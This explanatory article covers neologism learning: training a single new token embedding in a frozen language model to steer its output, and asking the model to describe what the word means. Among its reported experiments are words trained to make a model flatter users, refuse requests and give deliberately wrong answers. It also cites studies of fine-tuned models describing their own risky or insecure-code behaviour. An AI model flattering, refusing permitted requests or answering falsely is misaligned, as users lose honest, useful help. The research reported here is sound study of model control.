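# Neologism learning: teaching language models new words for concepts

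## The argument that people and models need new shared words

Neologism learning is a method for teaching a language model a neologism, or newly coined word. Researchers add the word to the model's vocabulary, then use examples of a concept to train the word's meaning. The method grew out of the argument in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) that people cannot understand AI systems with the words they already have, and should coin new ones for people and machines to share.

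The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, released the paper in February 2025 and published it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It appeared in the track for position papers, which defend a direction for research. The paper includes a few small experiments, but Hewitt and colleagues say their position does not depend on any particular implementation, so the paper relies mainly on reasoning.

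A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a whole word or a fragment of one. The model can only calculate with numbers, so it represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's weights are all the numbers it has learned, including the embeddings, and they determine which token it produces next. Ordinary training changes these weights. Neologism learning keeps them fixed, or "frozen", adds a token for the new word, and adjusts only that token's embedding. If a prompt doesn't include the new word, the model behaves as it did before.

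Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, beyond recording its outputs. Steering means making a model's output show a chosen concept, such as brevity. Hewitt and colleagues treat both as a single problem of communication, in which people have to convey concepts to the model to steer it and learn concepts from the model to understand it.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

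The idea behind the argument is older than the paper. The abstract of Kim's 2022 ICLR keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, already names the goal of an imperfect but useful language that would let people learn from AI. Hewitt and colleagues reuse a diagram from that period, in which one circle, H, holds the concepts people have and another, M, holds the concepts a machine has. The circles overlap only in part, so some concepts belong to people alone (H − M) and some to the machine alone (M − H). Even in the overlap, Hewitt and colleagues expect careful inspection to reveal differences, such as between a machine's notion of sentiment or good code and ours.

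They take this mismatch as a premise, and say so. How good is the evidence for it?

Human and machine concepts overlap a good deal. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside DeepMind's chess program and found many strong correspondences with human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The usual example for M − H is instead move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move astonished expert players, and the program went on to win. Kim's keynote also used the match, as AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports.

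Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo "may have had a general concept" behind Move 37, one that nobody has yet understood. They may be right, but the move is rather weak evidence for this, though a vivid example. A very deep search through familiar ideas might also produce a surprising move, and we can't tell from one move which happened.

The chess study they cite does much better. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to extract concepts from AlphaZero that people lack and then teach them to people. They represented a concept as a vector v, a direction among the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a move). To find one, they took the line of play AlphaZero preferred in some position and set it beside a line that its search had rated lower. They then looked for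 the sparsest vector, roughly the one with the fewest non-zero entries, that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the inferior line. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)

This produces many vectors, most of which are not useful. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each remaining vector from two sets of building blocks, one drawn from AlphaZero's games and the other from human games. They discarded a concept if AlphaZero's games did not give the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

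Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved chess puzzles built around the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and then solved a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. One grandmaster improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the others from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their combined score was 13 of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 after. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

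These are small numbers, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Each grandmaster had a different set of concepts, so each concept was tested on only one person with a handful of puzzles. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain fewer than three standard errors from zero instead of seven. When the student was a computer, Schut and colleagues checked that lessons on a concept worked better than lessons on random AlphaZero positions. They ran no such check on the grandmasters, who may, as they acknowledge, simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

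Still, this is evidence that a machine can hold teachable chess ideas that the best human players lack. It doesn't show that new words help, though, because the grandmasters never saw a label for any concept. Schut and colleagues say they used puzzles to bypass the need for a shared language. So the best evidence for the premise comes from a study in which people seem to have learned machine concepts without new vocabulary.

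One argument for new words is that the researchers found it hard to label the concepts in their findings without oversimplifying. They concede that it is not immediately clear what two puzzles illustrating the same concept have in common, and they remark that a truly novel concept may need a new term. A grandmaster who finds the right move on a new puzzle has learned something but cannot easily explain it to others.

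In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a chess program that could teach a player a new concept through conversation. The program would give the concept a name, such as "super_chess_37", design puzzles around it and answer the player's questions. Nobody has built such a program. Even in this imagined example, the player would learn much of the concept from the puzzles and conversation, and the name would help the player and the program keep referring to the same thing.

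### What a new word is supposed to do

Hewitt and colleagues describe three standing problems in interpretability and argue that coining words eases each of them.

The most basic reason is the difference in concepts. If a machine sorts the world in ways people do not, people need some way to refer to its categories before they can study them, and a word is a simple way to do this. The authors note that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. They add that a useful neologism must name a concept the learner is already close to understanding. They call this condition proximity, borrowing from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best just beyond what they can already do alone. World champions were the right people to learn AlphaZero's concepts because their knowledge was closest to what it had learned.

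Words that catch on also tend to have an intermediate level of abstraction. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one particular table, because nobody would use it twice, and few words are as general as "thing", because such words convey so little. There is room for variety within that range, since "doomscroll" is fairly precise and "vibe" is loose, and both caught on. Descriptions of a network can also be too detailed or too general. Its exact arithmetic is a complete description, but a person would learn almost nothing from it. Saying that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is true but too vague to be much use.

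English words reach a useful level of abstraction because many speakers try them out over years and drop the failures. It is less clear that a token researchers train on a set of examples will reach one too, because it hasn't gone through this process. Its level of abstraction depends on the examples chosen.

The last problem is confirmation bias. Researchers like finding human-looking concepts in networks, and a familiar label makes it easy to stop investigating. The paper's example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit OpenAI researchers found in a network in 2017. Its activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks "sentiment_M", with M for machine, because it only partly coincides with the human concept. The separate name reminds researchers that the rest remains unexplained.

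The advice goes back at least to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. McDermott suggested calling the code "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts, drawing on the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. The danger has grown now that language models assign the labels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can give a fluent, confident name to a statistical pattern that no person would recognise as a concept, and that a second model shown the same evidence may approve the name.

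The word "sentiment_M" only partly meets McDermott's standard, because it keeps the human word and adds a subscript, and people drop subscripts. "Super_chess_37" comes closer to meeting it.

Another advantage of words over most interpretability tools is that they combine. Someone who has the word "house" can make "houseboat" and "courthouse", and can ask for a bigger house or no house at all, without explaining each time what a house is. Hewitt and colleagues want words for machine concepts to combine in the same way. Suppose a new word stands for what a model treats as a good answer, and the only problem with such answers is that they are too long. A user could then ask for that kind of answer, but short. Whether trained words combine this way has to be tested experimentally.

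### Four objections

The paper sets out four opposing views and answers each. The answers vary in quality.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap will not close without help. Some people expect larger models to close it, because the area shared with people has grown as models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and working code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples, such as a meaningless word in a prompt that completely changes the response, will continue to baffle people. They add that machines that outperform people will widen the gap because, by definition, they will do things people do not yet know how to do.

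The step from ability to concepts in that second point is too quick. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one possible source of superhuman play, separate from new knowledge, and a machine that only calculates further would need no new vocabulary. But the optimists have not shown convergence either. The nearest evidence concerns whether models come to resemble one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), finds support for the view that different models arrive at similar algorithms, but much weaker support for the view that they share internal representations. Even full agreement among models would not settle the matter, because two models could converge on a distinction that no human has, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out.

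Another objection is that a complete map of the network, showing every feature, what each one does and the circuits that connect them, would be enough to explain it. The reply is that this approach scales badly and would not be enough anyway, because biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still do not meaningfully understand the worm. The claim about scaling is fairly well supported. Barez and colleagues report that circuit analyses are often incomplete and become very resource-intensive for large models, although they regard these as open challenges and not as fundamental barriers. The worm is a poor analogy, because its wiring diagram shows only which cells connect to which, while the map proposed in the objection would also show what each feature does.

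A related camp holds that abstraction is a defect and that the gold standard is an exact account of the mechanism. Hewitt and colleagues reply that everyone abstracts, because any account has to stop somewhere, whether at circuits, single units, the silicon or its atoms. This seems right, and *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can make a vast model intelligible without bringing in human-made categories and boundaries. But researchers also draw a boundary when they pick the examples that define a new word, and the word may reflect their choice as much as anything native to the model. The reply shows that some abstraction is unavoidable, but not that a single word is the right amount.

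The last and most serious objection is that existing words may be enough. People often extend their knowledge by combining words they already have, and machine concepts may just need long descriptions. The authors concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, if at length and awkwardly. But they argue that this would stifle communication, as it would if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.

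Pierucci and colleagues argue that in an idealised network with infinitely many internal states, some distinctions among the states cannot be described, because there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. A real network has finitely many states, so one could in principle describe any distinction by listing the states on one side of it, but some descriptions may be too long for anyone to write or read. If there are N states, there are 2^N ways to divide them into two groups, though most of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the network does.

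So the argument supports the claim that short, combinable names for machine concepts would be convenient for people. That claim is useful, but weaker than the title's claim that we *can't* understand AI with the words we have. Hewitt has since kept to the stronger claim, writing in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that human languages as they now exist "are not up to the challenge". The case for neologisms easily meets the more modest standard in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which says that new terms are useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved.

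The best defence of the title is probably that people can't understand something if its description is too long to hold in mind. Chess players think with "fork" and "pin", and would think much worse if they had to spell both out every time. This defence may well be right, but "fork" helps people who have already seen forks. A short name for a concept in M − H is no use until somebody has taught the concept, because the listener has never seen anything like it. Pierucci and colleagues separate designation (fixing the thing under study) from interpretation (saying what it means in human terms). A new word provides designation straight away. Hewitt and colleagues also count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, and their example is control. A word could pass that test even if nobody who used it understood what it meant.

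Part of the argument has since entered the field's vocabulary. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they cite the position paper by Hewitt and colleagues for the view that a concept need not have a natural human description. They also take the paper to suggest that some of a model's internal computations may have no faithful description in natural language, though Hewitt and colleagues had allowed that a description might always exist. Barez and colleagues call the study of such nameless concepts underexplored. That may be slow to change, since even their survey reserves the word "feature", the basic unit in most of the methods it covers, for representations of concepts that people can interpret. Pierucci and colleagues similarly complain that the field's tools mostly look for concepts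 that researchers could already name. They consider it an open empirical question whether trained language models contain any concepts beyond human reach.

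## Experiments on whether a new word can control a model

Control is easier to test than understanding because researchers can put the new word in a request and measure how much the response changes. Most of the evidence comes from *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, in which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues worked on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They released the study in October 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

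### How researchers train the word

Suppose researchers want a word for short answers. They add one token, written here as "~short", to the model's vocabulary and copy its initial embedding from a "starting word", an ordinary word unrelated to length. They then collect questions and add "Give me a ~short answer." to each.

Each request comes with a short response, which is marked as chosen, and a rejected response that is roughly what the model would have written anyway. Training adjusts only the embedding of ~short to make the chosen responses more probable. The name "~short" is only for human readers. The model never receives the letters "short", so the new word can get its meaning only from the examples and the existing word whose embedding it started with.

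In symbols, training looks for

minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻) across the training examples,

where E_w is the new word's embedding, x is a request containing the word, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses. The loss L, known as APO-up, is

L = −log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|x)/p(y⁻|x) − log p₀(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] ) − log σ( β log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) ).

Here p is the probability the model currently assigns to a response, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant (0.2 in the position paper).

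The first term shrinks as the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one rise above their original level. It can also shrink when both responses become less probable, if the rejected one falls faster. Hewitt and colleagues saw this happen in early trials for the position paper, and the model's writing degenerated. The second term counters this by rewarding a rise in the probability of the chosen response. Before training, the expression inside each σ is zero and the loss is about 1.39. If training makes the chosen response 150 times more probable and leaves the rejected one unchanged, both expressions rise to about 1 and the loss falls to about 0.63.

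The position paper and the October preprint both print a plus sign before the p₀ ratio in the first term. The minus sign above follows *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), which tested the method on another model. The minus sign also fits the position paper's verbal description, in which the odds are measured against their original value, so the plus is probably a misprint. Training with the plus would still push in the same direction, but at first it would push hardest on the examples where the model most favoured the rejected response.

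An older technique, soft prompting, also trains embeddings for a frozen model, but it puts them in front of every input for a given task, and they aren't meant to behave like words. A neologism goes inside an ordinary sentence, and the user decides when to include it. If a prompt doesn't contain the word, the model never reads the new embedding. Hewitt and colleagues also stop the model from producing the token, which guarantees that its behaviour on such prompts is unchanged. Park and colleagues allow the model to produce it, so the token can take a little probability from other words.

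### The first demonstrations

The position paper tried the method on an earlier and smaller model, Gemma 2B, with three words.

The first experiment replaced "Ensure" with a neologism in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the chosen responses, with repeated reminders of how many words to add or cut, and its first attempts served as the rejected responses. On the test questions, Gemma often reached the requested length with the neologism but never with "Ensure". The test measured only length. The paper's sample tiramisu recipe gets some of its length from a troubleshooting list, which mistakenly warns against using too little powdered sugar, an ingredient the recipe doesn't include.

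Hewitt and colleagues tested a second word, which stood for diversity, by asking Gemma to pick a number from 1 to 9 and calculating its chance of picking a given target within a set number of tries. Random guessing succeeds 69% of the time within ten tries. Without the word, Gemma strongly favours 5 and 7, so even 100 tries give it only about a 20% chance on average. The diversity word spread out its guesses and sharply raised that chance.

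The third word stood for answers that the model itself rates as good. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5. The highest-rated became the chosen response and the lowest-rated the rejected one. When Hewitt and colleagues then used the new word to ask for "extremely" good responses, Gemma rated them 3.8 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. They give no score for responses written without the word, so the result doesn't show that the word makes responses better than Gemma's usual ones. Gemma also tended to give refusals its lowest ratings, and the paper's sample "extremely not" good answer is a refusal to provide a recipe, so much of the difference may come from refusals.

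### Seven simple concepts

The October study is much more systematic. Hewitt and colleagues trained a separate word for each of seven concepts, using 700 questions with three pairs of responses each, or 2,100 training examples per word. A stronger model wrote the chosen responses following instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." They then tested each word on 100 new questions.

To compare concepts with different units, they report the gap closed:

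gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (training score − normal score).

Park and colleagues, for example, trained the neologism ~short on answers that averaged 41.2 words. Their model's answers averaged 303.1 words normally and 53.0 words with the neologism, which closed 95.5% of the gap between the model's normal length and that of the training examples (250.1 of 261.9 words).

The table below gives the results for Gemma-3-4B. The last column shows the gap closed by a simpler "likelihood" loss, which raises the probability of the chosen responses without using the rejected ones.

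| Concept | Normal | Training examples | With neologism | Gap closed | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% | 4% |
| Short text (words) | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% | 103% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% | 99% |
| Frequent "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% | 30% |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% | 65% |
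| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% | 79% |
| Wrong answers (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% | 110% |
| Average | | | | 92% | 70% |

These results show strong control for a single trained embedding, with one clear failure, on long text. But the measure slightly overstates success. A score above 100% means that the model went further than the examples, and 54-word answers may be too short for a user who wanted 90. The scores also don't measure whether the short or flattering answers were otherwise good.

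The words also worked better in some sentences than in others. The original training used one phrasing, "Give me a ~concept answer". In a follow-up with five of the concepts, words trained this way closed 101% of the gap on that phrasing but an average of 75% across a wider set, so the effect of the original training depended partly on that particular sentence. Training on 16 phrasings, six of them negated, raised the average across the wider set to 96%.

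Five further concepts came from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and included references to islands, references to payments and forms of the word "write". For these, a judge model also checked quality, scoring each response from 0 to 2 for showing the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. A zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. The new words worked, but they gave no more control than describing the concept to Gemma in plain English. The neologisms scored between 1.54 and 1.91 and the descriptions between 1.72 and 1.92, with the neologism clearly behind only on payments (1.54 against 1.72).

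### Using several words at once

Much of the argument for using words rather than other steering tools is that words can be combined, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Hewitt and colleagues put two separately trained words in one request, the words closed 52% of the gap on average, or 76% after training on the 16 phrasings. Penalizing unusually large embeddings improved results on most requests but lowered the two-word figure from 76% to 54%.

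The experiments also tested negation, as in "not ~concept", and scored it as 100% minus the gap closed. Words trained on one phrasing scored 76% when a single concept was negated, so about a quarter of the unwanted behaviour still appeared. A word that had no effect would have scored 100%, so this is weak evidence that the model understood the negation.

A harder experiment trained three words together. "Short" and "numerical" (containing more digits) are easy to describe. "Likely" meant that Gemini, a stronger model, assigned a higher average probability to the response than to a reference answer. The training set included responses with two or all three of these properties, so a single example could help train several words. The experiment compared the new words with few-shot prompting, using five examples in the prompt. The table shows the success rate for single concepts and, for combinations,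 the harmonic mean of the success rates, which one low score pulls down heavily.

| Request | Few-shot prompting | Neologisms |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Few-shot prompting was as good or better wherever "likely" was absent, and clearly better on "short". The neologisms' advantage comes entirely from "likely".

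Much of what the model learned from the word for "likely" seems to be brevity. When asked only for a "likely" answer, the model gave a short one 63% of the time. Asking only for a "short" answer produced a likely one more often (72%) than asking for "likely" did (67%). Hewitt and colleagues reply that the model does not simply shorten its answers, since only 4% were short when they asked for "numerical" and "likely" together. This is a fair point, because adding "likely" to "numerical" raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24% with almost no shortening. The word therefore had some effect beyond shortening answers, though not a large one.

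Of all the words in these two papers, only "likely" and the earlier word for "good" were defined by a machine's judgement. The rest named concepts that people already had and could state in a sentence, and the researchers usually did so to generate the training data. The experiments are therefore mostly about conveying human concepts to machines, and they provide much less evidence about the machine concepts that the position paper proposed naming.

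### Prompts and fine-tuning as alternatives

If people can already describe most of these concepts, they can also ask for them directly or show the model examples. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of an invented word in the prompt, without any training. For five of the simple concepts, this closed 46% of the gap in Gemma-3-4B, compared with 101% for trained words. But it closed 96% in Gemini-2.5-Flash and 86% in Gemini-2.5-Pro. Both Gemini models closed only about 40% of the gap for wrong answers, and otherwise learned the words well. So training may have a large advantage over examples mainly in small models.

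Park and colleagues compared the method with plain instructions, using the open model Mistral 7B. They trained ~short for answers under 50 words and ~kidmode for answers suited to schoolchildren, and tested both on 300 questions. For short answers, the neologism closed 95.5% of the gap and an ordinary instruction closed 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the neologism closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Park and colleagues had used the same instructions to generate the training examples, so each neologism was a short substitute for a sentence the model could already follow.

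Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. They trained similar tokens for behaviours that a program can check, froze them, and then trained another token meaning "and" to join them. The tokens worked better than written instructions, and the two together worked better still. The "and" token also joined behaviours that were not used in its training, and the gains were greater in larger models. This counts against the idea that trained words only help small models, but the use of a specially trained "and" suggests that ordinary English may not be enough to join such tokens reliably.

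Park and colleagues also compared neologisms with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to add to it:

W + (α/r) Σ uⱼvⱼᵀ,

where the sum runs over r pairs of vectors u and v, and α sets the size of the correction. With r = 8 this meant 3,407,872 trainable numbers, 832 times as many as the 4,096 in a neologism's embedding. Even so, LoRA closed only 60.3% of the gap for child-friendly answers. For short answers its average was worse than no training (−16.5%), because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Its median answer closed 86.9%.

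This comparison doesn't show that neologisms beat fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's endless repetition suggests bad training settings, and Park and colleagues say they did not search for good ones. They describe the two setups as matched, but ~kidmode had ten passes through the data and LoRA had five. Each pass took 54 minutes for ~kidmode and 89 for LoRA, a smaller saving than the parameter count suggests, because training even one embedding means running calculations back through the whole model. With twice as many passes, ~kidmode took longer overall. Neologisms do offer users convenience, because they can switch the behaviour on for one request by typing a word, and the same model can hold many such words.

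That benefit shrinks if the words interfere with one another. When Park and colleagues used both of their new words in one request, the answers stayed short (84.5% of the gap closed) but mostly stopped being child-friendly (23.4% of the gap closed).

### Training a word from its definition

All the words so far were trained on examples of behaviour, but Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained theirs on definitions. They took passages explaining a concept, replaced each mention of it with a new token, and adjusted that token's embedding until the frozen model (Llama 3.1 8B) predicted the passages as well as possible.

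Sastre and Rosá trained one token on 20 paragraphs to represent hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers, and tested it on 1,000 trivia questions. Telling the model to generate the concept raised false answers from 28.7% to 31.2%, and telling it not to generate the concept cut them to 21.9%. The second instruction also cut correct answers, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell slightly. The plain instruction "Do not generate hallucinations" cut false answers further, to 19.1%, with the same drawback.

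Another token worked better than its English name. In language teaching, recasting means repeating a learner's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake, so that "she like reading" gets the reply "She likes reading." Sastre and Rosá tested this on answers drawn from the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren. When an answer contained a mistake, the model recast it 62.3% of the time with the token, but only 16.7% when the prompt used the word "recasting". Putting all the definitions in the prompt had the highest rate, 94.0%, but it also made the model "correct" 90.1% of answers without mistakes, compared with 53.9% with the token, and more often omit the follow-up question it was supposed to ask.

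This is some of the best evidence that a trained word can be worth having. For this model, the English term had too weak an effect and the full explanation too strong a one, while the token's effect was usefully in between. But a single embedding can hold only so much. Sastre and Rosá also trained a token on a long article about a fictional tower in Montevideo. The model then wrote about a famous tower in roughly the right place, but often invented its dates, height and other details. The token seems to have drawn on ideas already in the model, without storing many new facts.

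### Words for skills

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, asked whether new words could also add abilities to a model. Each of their words is a string of 20 trained tokens, so it has more capacity than an ordinary neologism.

They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each. They then froze the model and trained neologisms for two new operations. One shifts the digits to the right, so that 472 becomes 247, and the other replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. The training examples combined each new operation with most of the old ones but always left one out. When the test paired a new operation with the one left out, accuracy averaged 72% for the shift and 85% for the replacement. When the training examples showed each new operation only by itself, accuracy fell to 46% and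 36%. A neologism seems to combine better with other operations if it was trained in a variety of combinations.

Longer strings of tokens did not always help. In a test with one old operation left out, accuracy on familiar combinations was nearly perfect with five or more tokens, but accuracy on unfamiliar ones began to drop beyond 20. Berthon and colleagues think a word with little capacity has to encode the skill itself instead of the combinations it was trained on.

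Berthon and colleagues also combined two new words that they had trained separately. The pair worked better than prompts containing up to 200 worked examples. A second test used Llama 3.2 3B and two forms of argument that it handled badly, *modus ponens* (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) and the statistical syllogism, which applies a generalisation about most members of a group to one of them. Each form had its own new word, trained on 300 examples that didn't involve the other form. When given both words, the model usually included both forms in one short text. Park and colleagues had less success with their pair, perhaps because Berthon and colleagues trained each word in combination with other skills from the start. But the second test covered only two skills and 50 requests.

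A follow-up paper, Berthon and van der Schaar's *Reasoning with Neologisms*, compared skill words with fine-tuning on string-manipulation problems. Simple fine-tuning made the model forget skills it already had. Learning skill words cannot cause this because the model stays frozen. Fine-tuning was still better at combining new skills with old ones, though its advantage was smaller in larger models.

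## Tests of whether a model can say what its new word means

A new word can control a model even when no one knows what the model learned from the examples. One way to find out is to ask the model. In an early, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers and then asked Gemma-3-4B for ten synonyms for it. The response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

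The Greek is made up, and nothing on the list means "brief". Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the team first took "lack" for a negative result. But when they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. Its tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same instruction cut the median response of the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had not been trained on the new word.

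A self-verbalization is a model's own description of a neologism's meaning in ordinary language. Plug-in evaluation replaces the neologism in a prompt with that description and measures whether the model behaves the same way. A machine-only synonym is an ordinary word, such as "lack", that seems to people unrelated to a concept but produces the concept's behaviour in a model.

"Lack" is a memorable example but fairly weak evidence. A person might well guess that a "lack answer" has something missing. Google made both models, so the transfer doesn't show that the synonym works for language models in general. Later results also suggest that the phrase "Give me a ... answer" can shorten Gemma's responses with many different words in the gap. "Corresponding" answers averaged 569 words, compared with 787 normally, and even "detailed" answers were slightly shorter than usual. The phrase probably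 doesn't explain the whole effect, since "record" answers had as many sentences as normal ones.

Hewitt also claims in the same post that "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does. Asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" may describe something in the training examples that the researchers' label missed. But this claim rests on an impression of the tone. By the study's measure, the number of sentences, "lack" is a poor substitute for the trained word, which brought responses down to 1.9 sentences.

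Earlier work gave some reason to expect models to describe what they had learned. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way, such as choosing risky gambles, could describe that behaviour without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced the effect with a very small adjustment to a single layer. They found that the effect was specific to each behaviour, so it may not reflect general self-knowledge. Many of their questions also suggested the answer, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", which makes them easier than describing a neologism in free text.

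### Two ways of asking

For the main study, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma about each of their seven simple concepts in two ways. First, they asked for a list of synonyms. The prompt also repeated the training phrase "Give me a ~concept answer" so that the word would have its usual effect. The researchers wrote the start of Gemma's reply themselves, agreeing to give a list, so that Gemma only had to fill it in. *We're talking past our models*, which applied the method to another model, reports that without such an opening, that model often treated the new word as a typo.

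The second was a survey of twelve questions, again with prefilled openings. It had four requests, each worded in three slightly different ways: for synonyms, for a description of the responses the word produces, for the tone Gemma will use, and for an instruction that would cause the behaviour. Gemma also answered a nearly identical survey without the new word. Gemini-2.5-Flash then read both sets of answers and condensed them into one instruction for the plug-in evaluation.

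The table shows how much of the gap each kind of self-verbalization closed.

| Concept | First synonym | Best synonym | Condensed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | −1% | 24% | 39% |
| Short text | 36% | 58% | 110% |
| Single sentence | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | 2% | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| Refusal | 23% | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | 13% | 24% | 127% |
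| Average | 25% | 39% | 83% |

On average, the condensed descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, which closed 92% of the gap, but they were far weaker for "like". Single synonyms did much worse, and the "best" column overstates their performance because it uses the highest score, selected after the test. The averages also depend heavily on "statement", which closed 86% of the gap for single-sentence answers. Without the single-sentence concept, the first synonyms average only 15%. "Record", from the same list as "statement", closed 0%, so not every listed synonym works.

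### What a high score means

The highest score in the table is 127%, for wrong answers, but Gemma's description of that concept is one of the least accurate. The researchers generated the training examples by asking for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, yet none of Gemma's twelve survey replies plainly describes the answers as false. Some describe fragments, misspellings and "a digital shrug", and two describe being friendly, helpful and clear. Another contains a proposal to answer every question with a random word from a list that includes "banana" and "bicycle".

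Gemini condensed all this into an instruction to give, among other things, a single random word or a random string of characters. Responses to that instruction scored 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.8 for the trained word. A random string is a wrong answer, but the description would lead a reader to expect gibberish from the word, whose training examples were meant to be mistaken answers. Plug-in evaluation can't detect this error, because it checks only whether two prompts get similar scores on one measure.

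Synonyms that seem natural to people can also score poorly. For long text, Gemma's synonyms included "extensive", "lengthy" and "voluminous", which are words a person would choose, but "lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap. For short text, "identical" closed 57%, though nobody would offer it as a synonym for "brief". Plug-in scores therefore don't measure how well a word conveys a concept to people.

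The test shows whether a description controls the model, but not whether people can learn the concept from that description. To test this, researchers could give people the description and ask them which of two responses the model wrote when prompted with the neologism.

Another problem is that the condensed instruction may not come from Gemma's descriptions. In one case, Gemma described the new word in terms of isolated thoughts and breaking ideas into small parts, but it filled many of its replies with "like". Gemini's instruction then told the model to use "like" frequently. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based this instruction on how the replies were written, not on anything Gemma had written about using "like".

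The flattery replies support the same conclusion. When asked in the survey what the word's responses were like, Gemma described them once as stilted, formal and neutral in tone, and twice as a playful way of avoiding a direct answer. Several of its other replies praised the user's brilliance. Gemini's instruction begins by asking for a warm compliment, and it closed 100% of the gap. Some of Gemma's replies about tone mention admiration for the user, so the instruction isn't purely Gemini's inference. But a capable model could have written most of it from seeing Gemma flatter people, without any self-description from Gemma.

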